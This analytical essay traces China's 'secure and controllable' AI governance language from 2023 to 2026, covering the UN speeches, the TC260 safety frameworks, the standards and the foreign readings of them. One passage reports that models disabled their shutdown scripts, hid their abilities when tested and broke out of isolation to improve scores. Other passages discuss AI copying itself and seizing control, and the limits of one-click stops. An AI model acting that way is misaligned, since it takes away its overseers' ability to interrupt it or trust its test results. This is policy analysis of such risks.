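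Corvino and Li found a similar combination. Four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17.32 percent thought it could threaten the human race. Corvino and Li compared their results with American polls from 2023, in which 51 to 61 percent supported a pause. The gap is large, but the polls used different wording, and students at China's two best-known universities are an unusual group. They also warned that respondents, who had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, may have given answers that the government would like, which matters most for the question on regulation. Opposition is hard to compare between the two Chinese surveys because the students could not answer that a pause would have no effect.

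### Zhang Jun's "stop button"

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used the phrase 安全可控, which had been largely missing from the debate. In the Chinese record of the meeting, the second of his five points begins 坚持安全可控, "adhere to being secure and controllable". He called for a system of risk warnings, testing throughout the life of an AI system, and measures to ensure that no risk would exceed human control and no machine would kill on its own. He also said that humans had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to the English text in the AGORA database, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

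The official English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), translates Zhang's 停止键 ("stop button") as "pause button". A reader who remembered the open letter could easily take this for an endorsement, but Zhang was talking about the ability to press the button. As with the right to halt a system in the 2021 norms, a laboratory could satisfy this demand and continue training larger models.

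The rest of the speech makes it even less likely that Zhang meant a moratorium. He said AI was still in its early stages, promised that China would "continue to prioritize development", and wanted developing countries to have equal access to the technology. He also accused unnamed developed countries of maliciously obstructing other countries' technological progress. A government with that complaint would have good reason to distrust an international limit on training, especially one that left American companies in the lead.

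Zhang came close to proposing a limit on development in one sentence, which said that leading technology companies should avoid "developing or using risky technologies" that might have serious negative consequences. Unlike the fifth principle, his sentence specifies who is responsible. But he gave no threshold for deciding which technologies were too risky, and did not say who would check. The leading companies were also mostly American, so the demand would have placed little burden on China.

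Zeng Yi, an invited expert at the same meeting, was far more alarmed. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that it might take decades to find a reason for a superintelligent system to protect humans. He asked for effective human control of all AI-enabled weapons and for a working group on AI, but did not repeat the call for a pause.

### What such language signalled

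Foreign observers had been arguing since April about whether Chinese statements on AI risk meant that Beijing might join an international agreement to slow development. Draft rules for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 11 April, prompted the debate. The draft would require companies to submit their technology for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. Fortune compared this with the pause letter and concluded, "here's China implementing its own self-limitations".

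Sceptics thought the optimists were reading far too much into a public-relations exercise. They argued that even if every provision became law, the result would be domestic regulation of data and training by a government that feared for social stability and wanted to win the AI race. Such regulation would not show that China wanted to slow AI development, just as regulating nuclear power stations does not show that a country wants to give up nuclear weapons.

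The analogy is good, but the evidence still has some value. A government that inspects its own developers has at least accepted that some models should wait for approval, and it acquires some of the staff and methods that a treaty would need. Even without sharing the signatories' fear of extinction, Chinese leaders might welcome a limit that also bound American laboratories if they saw foreign chatbots as a threat to stability. The draft's strictness is also hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing cared only about winning. It required training data to be truthful and accurate, a standard that a model trained on much of the internet could hardly meet.

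The sceptics relied largely on personal impressions, and cited few sources, for their claim that hardly anyone in China took such ideas seriously. The signatures, newspaper articles and surveys of 2023 and 2024 count against that claim, although none of them shows what senior leaders thought. The sceptics had the better case on the likelihood of a treaty. Concordia AI took Zhang's speech as a sign of official concern about extreme risks, but was still unsure whether the Chinese government, or any other, would act on them. By then the regulator had dropped the strict requirement on training data. It had also apparently exempted research that was not open to the public, which would include training a dangerous model before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it.

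## Rules, standards and diplomacy from August 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, a month after the internet regulator softened its rules for generative AI, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, proposed a much stricter model AI law. According to Concordia AI, they wanted a "negative list" of the riskiest kinds of AI. Anyone who wished to research, develop or provide a product on the list would need a government permit. Article 25 made the permit depend on preventing a loss of control, which called for staff who understood human supervision and for technical measures to keep the AI secure and controllable. Under Article 50, providers would also have to ensure that a person could intervene or take over at any point while the service ran automatically.

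The scholars meant operator control and made it a condition for starting work on a listed system, which the expert committee did not do in its fifth principle.

The draft is unofficial and has no legal force. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it was planning its own AI law, but Xinhua's July 2026 list of China's main AI rules still did not include a general AI law. The list consisted of the amended Cybersecurity Law, separate rules for synthetic media and generative AI, and various standards.

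In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs brought this vocabulary into diplomacy with its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, an appeal to all countries that has no legal force. The ministry calls for shared standards that make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese text uses the same soft verb as the fifth principle, 不断提升 ("continuously improve"). The ministry is firmer with developers, who should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build trustworthy systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The fifth principle includes the same four qualities, but with the word "gradually". In a passage that does not use "controllable", the ministry also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint that fits American export controls on chips.

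### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025

TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to put the initiative into practice. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, Geopolitechs argues that the internet regulator was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

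TC260 sorted the risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks come from the models, data and computing systems themselves, such as a chatbot inventing facts. "Application" risks come from how people use AI, such as a criminal using a model to write phishing emails. TC260 listed technical countermeasures and broader policy measures for each risk, then gave guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

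TC260 addressed control in all three senses. It warned that certain countries might cut off chips, software and tools, and recommended developing these jointly and diversifying suppliers. It worried about AI's effects on public opinion and the "traditional social order". It also told users in government and critical infrastructure to keep AI "subject to human control" and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

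Loss of control comes up twice. The first mention concerns ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car that malfunctions after an attack. The second is the last item on the list of risks, under ethics, where TC260 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The only technical countermeasure it assigned to this danger was emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and public health, but these would be of little use against a system that escaped from a laboratory.

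In a more ambitious measure, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring safety protection from design to maintenance. The Future of Life Institute had also suggested measuring computation, but TC260 gave no figure for its threshold.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for "self-reliant and controllable" hardware and software. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). As in 2018, he used one expression for dependence on suppliers and another for risk. His remarks are instructions to officials and create no duties for companies. In July the foreign ministry appealed again to other governments with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for "a widely recognized safety governance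 framework".

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework followed on 15 September 2025. It added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider consequences of AI, such as unemployment and pressure on electricity and water supplies. It also introduced risk grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, lists five, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale. A shop's chatbot would presumably get a low grade, and a capable model running a national power grid a very high one. TC260 left each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme.

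TC260 no longer put loss of control at the bottom of the list. It made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles, and wrote in an appendix that people must keep the final say at critical stages. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes TC260's warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. For extreme situations, TC260 proposed circuit breakers, which in engineering cut a system off automatically when something goes wrong, and "one-click control", which lets a person do so.

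How much these devices help depends on what has gone wrong. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It separated two meanings of 失控 (loss of control). A system may stop following its rules or its users' wishes, or people may lose the ability to manage it. A one-click stop can deal with a disobedient model that people can still manage, but it can do little about a model that has copied itself to somebody else's servers.

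### Open-weight models

The same problem arises, even if the model does not misbehave, when a company publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of these risks by the Chinese government. TC260 warned that a flaw in an open model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Its countermeasure was to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it is hard to disagree, since an assessment cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

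Open weights also show that different senses of control can conflict. A user who has downloaded a model need not fear that a foreign supplier will withdraw it, but the supplier can no longer shut that copy down. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers have promoted open models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them.

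### Standards and laws in force

The clearest numerical requirements concern a model's output. They appear in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, known as GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek took part in the drafting, which TC260 oversaw. A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample the data again after collection. At least 90 percent of a sample of the trained model's output must be free of 31 listed risks. The company must also regularly check the model for back doors.

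GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, like the 2018 series on processors, but it is meant to support a mandatory process. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator, so a company that ignores the standard may have trouble registering. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

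The fifth principle had no such thresholds. However, the two thresholds measure the authorities' control of social effects, and a model could meet both even if it never stopped on command.

The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding but much vaguer. Its new article on AI, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It does not contain the phrase "secure and controllable", and it sets goals for the authorities without specifying what companies must do.

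The ethics-review measures of March 2026 have come closest to making operator control a binding requirement. But they set no equivalent of the 90 percent threshold, so much depends on how strict the reviewers are.

### The phrase in 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a four-point speech. Xinhua reported one point as 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, "strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Xi added that AI must always remain under human control. Within two months TC260 had copied the slogan into its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) as a guiding principle, along with Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

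Version 3.0 also treats loss of control as a current risk, listing disobedience among the defects of existing models. Two years earlier, TC260 had treated it as a future risk under ethics. Citing industry reports, Version 3.0 describes models that disabled the shutdown script after receiving a shutdown command, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes test results harder to trust. It also acknowledges more openly that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair a flaw in every copy at once.

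Version 3.0 is still guidance. In a television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that it is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. According to the interviewer, it also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Ignoring these prohibitions does not in itself break the law unless a binding rule adopts them.

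Officials admit that testing is incomplete. In the state broadcaster 央视新闻's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a government research institute, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Li's description is evidence of a testing procedure, but not of how many models fail it. There is no known public case of a Chinese regulator penalising a developer because people could not control its model.

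Companies have also adopted the phrase. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, uses it in a voluntary commitment on AI governance that combines safety checks throughout a system's life with trusted chips, software and data. The commitment therefore covers both operator control over how the system behaves and supply-chain control over where it comes from.

On 1 December 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, calling for a "secure and controllable AI development system". *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, republished it on its website. Zhang wants close monitoring of high-risk systems, records for auditors, and human intervention as a last resort. Zhang also proposes entry controls for high-risk applications and a negative list to mark the red lines. These proposals sound much like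 the scholars' draft of 2023, except that Zhang's entry controls cover applications and do not mention research. As a provincial academic, Zhang cannot impose these controls.

### Concern, growth, censorship or self-reliance

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the most hopeful reading. MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, collected Chinese statements that it takes as signs of a desire to coordinate. They include Xi's July speech and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a huge and obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

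These words come from very senior people, and TC260 quickly copied Xi's slogan, which shows that such words affect what officials write. But the official statements in the memo include no offer to limit training. MIRI also shortened Xi's remark about loss of control. In Xinhua's Chinese version, Xi called in the same sentence for precision in how strictly the authorities regulate, and he wanted AI to be a horse that runs "both fast and steadily". MIRI could fairly reply that governments seldom offer limits before negotiations, and that its memo claims only a willingness to engage.

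Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, interviewed dozens of people for a more cautious account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). They studied CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee, is one of the network's leading figures. The researchers found that its experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. But its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not test advanced models itself, although some of its members did. The government probably supported the network mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth.

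Version 3.0 supports their point about growth, since TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The best reply is that a government can want growth and still fear losing control, and that official texts have become much more specific since the Carnegie study came out in June 2025. Singer partly accepted this four months later, when he and Sheehan wrote that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

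Sheehan and Singer also argue that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary. GB/T 45654 fits this reading well, because it is aimed mainly at services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and its numerical tests concern content. This is the most convincing reading of what companies must do to launch a chatbot. It explains less well why the ethics-review measures cover human intervention, or why TC260 now worries about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. The regulator could also add tests for such behaviour to the registration system if it wanted to.

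Xi's April 2025 speech and the warnings about severed supply chains in versions 1.0 and 3.0 give some support to the view that the principle is mainly about technological self-reliance. China is constrained by its dependence on foreign chips, and the government has worried about this for longer than about runaway AI. But TC260 treats supply as one risk among many, and in 2024 it recommended open-source technology and a wider range of suppliers, not only Chinese ones. Chinese chips also would not solve the problem TC260 described in 2026, because a model could disable its shutdown script on any processor.
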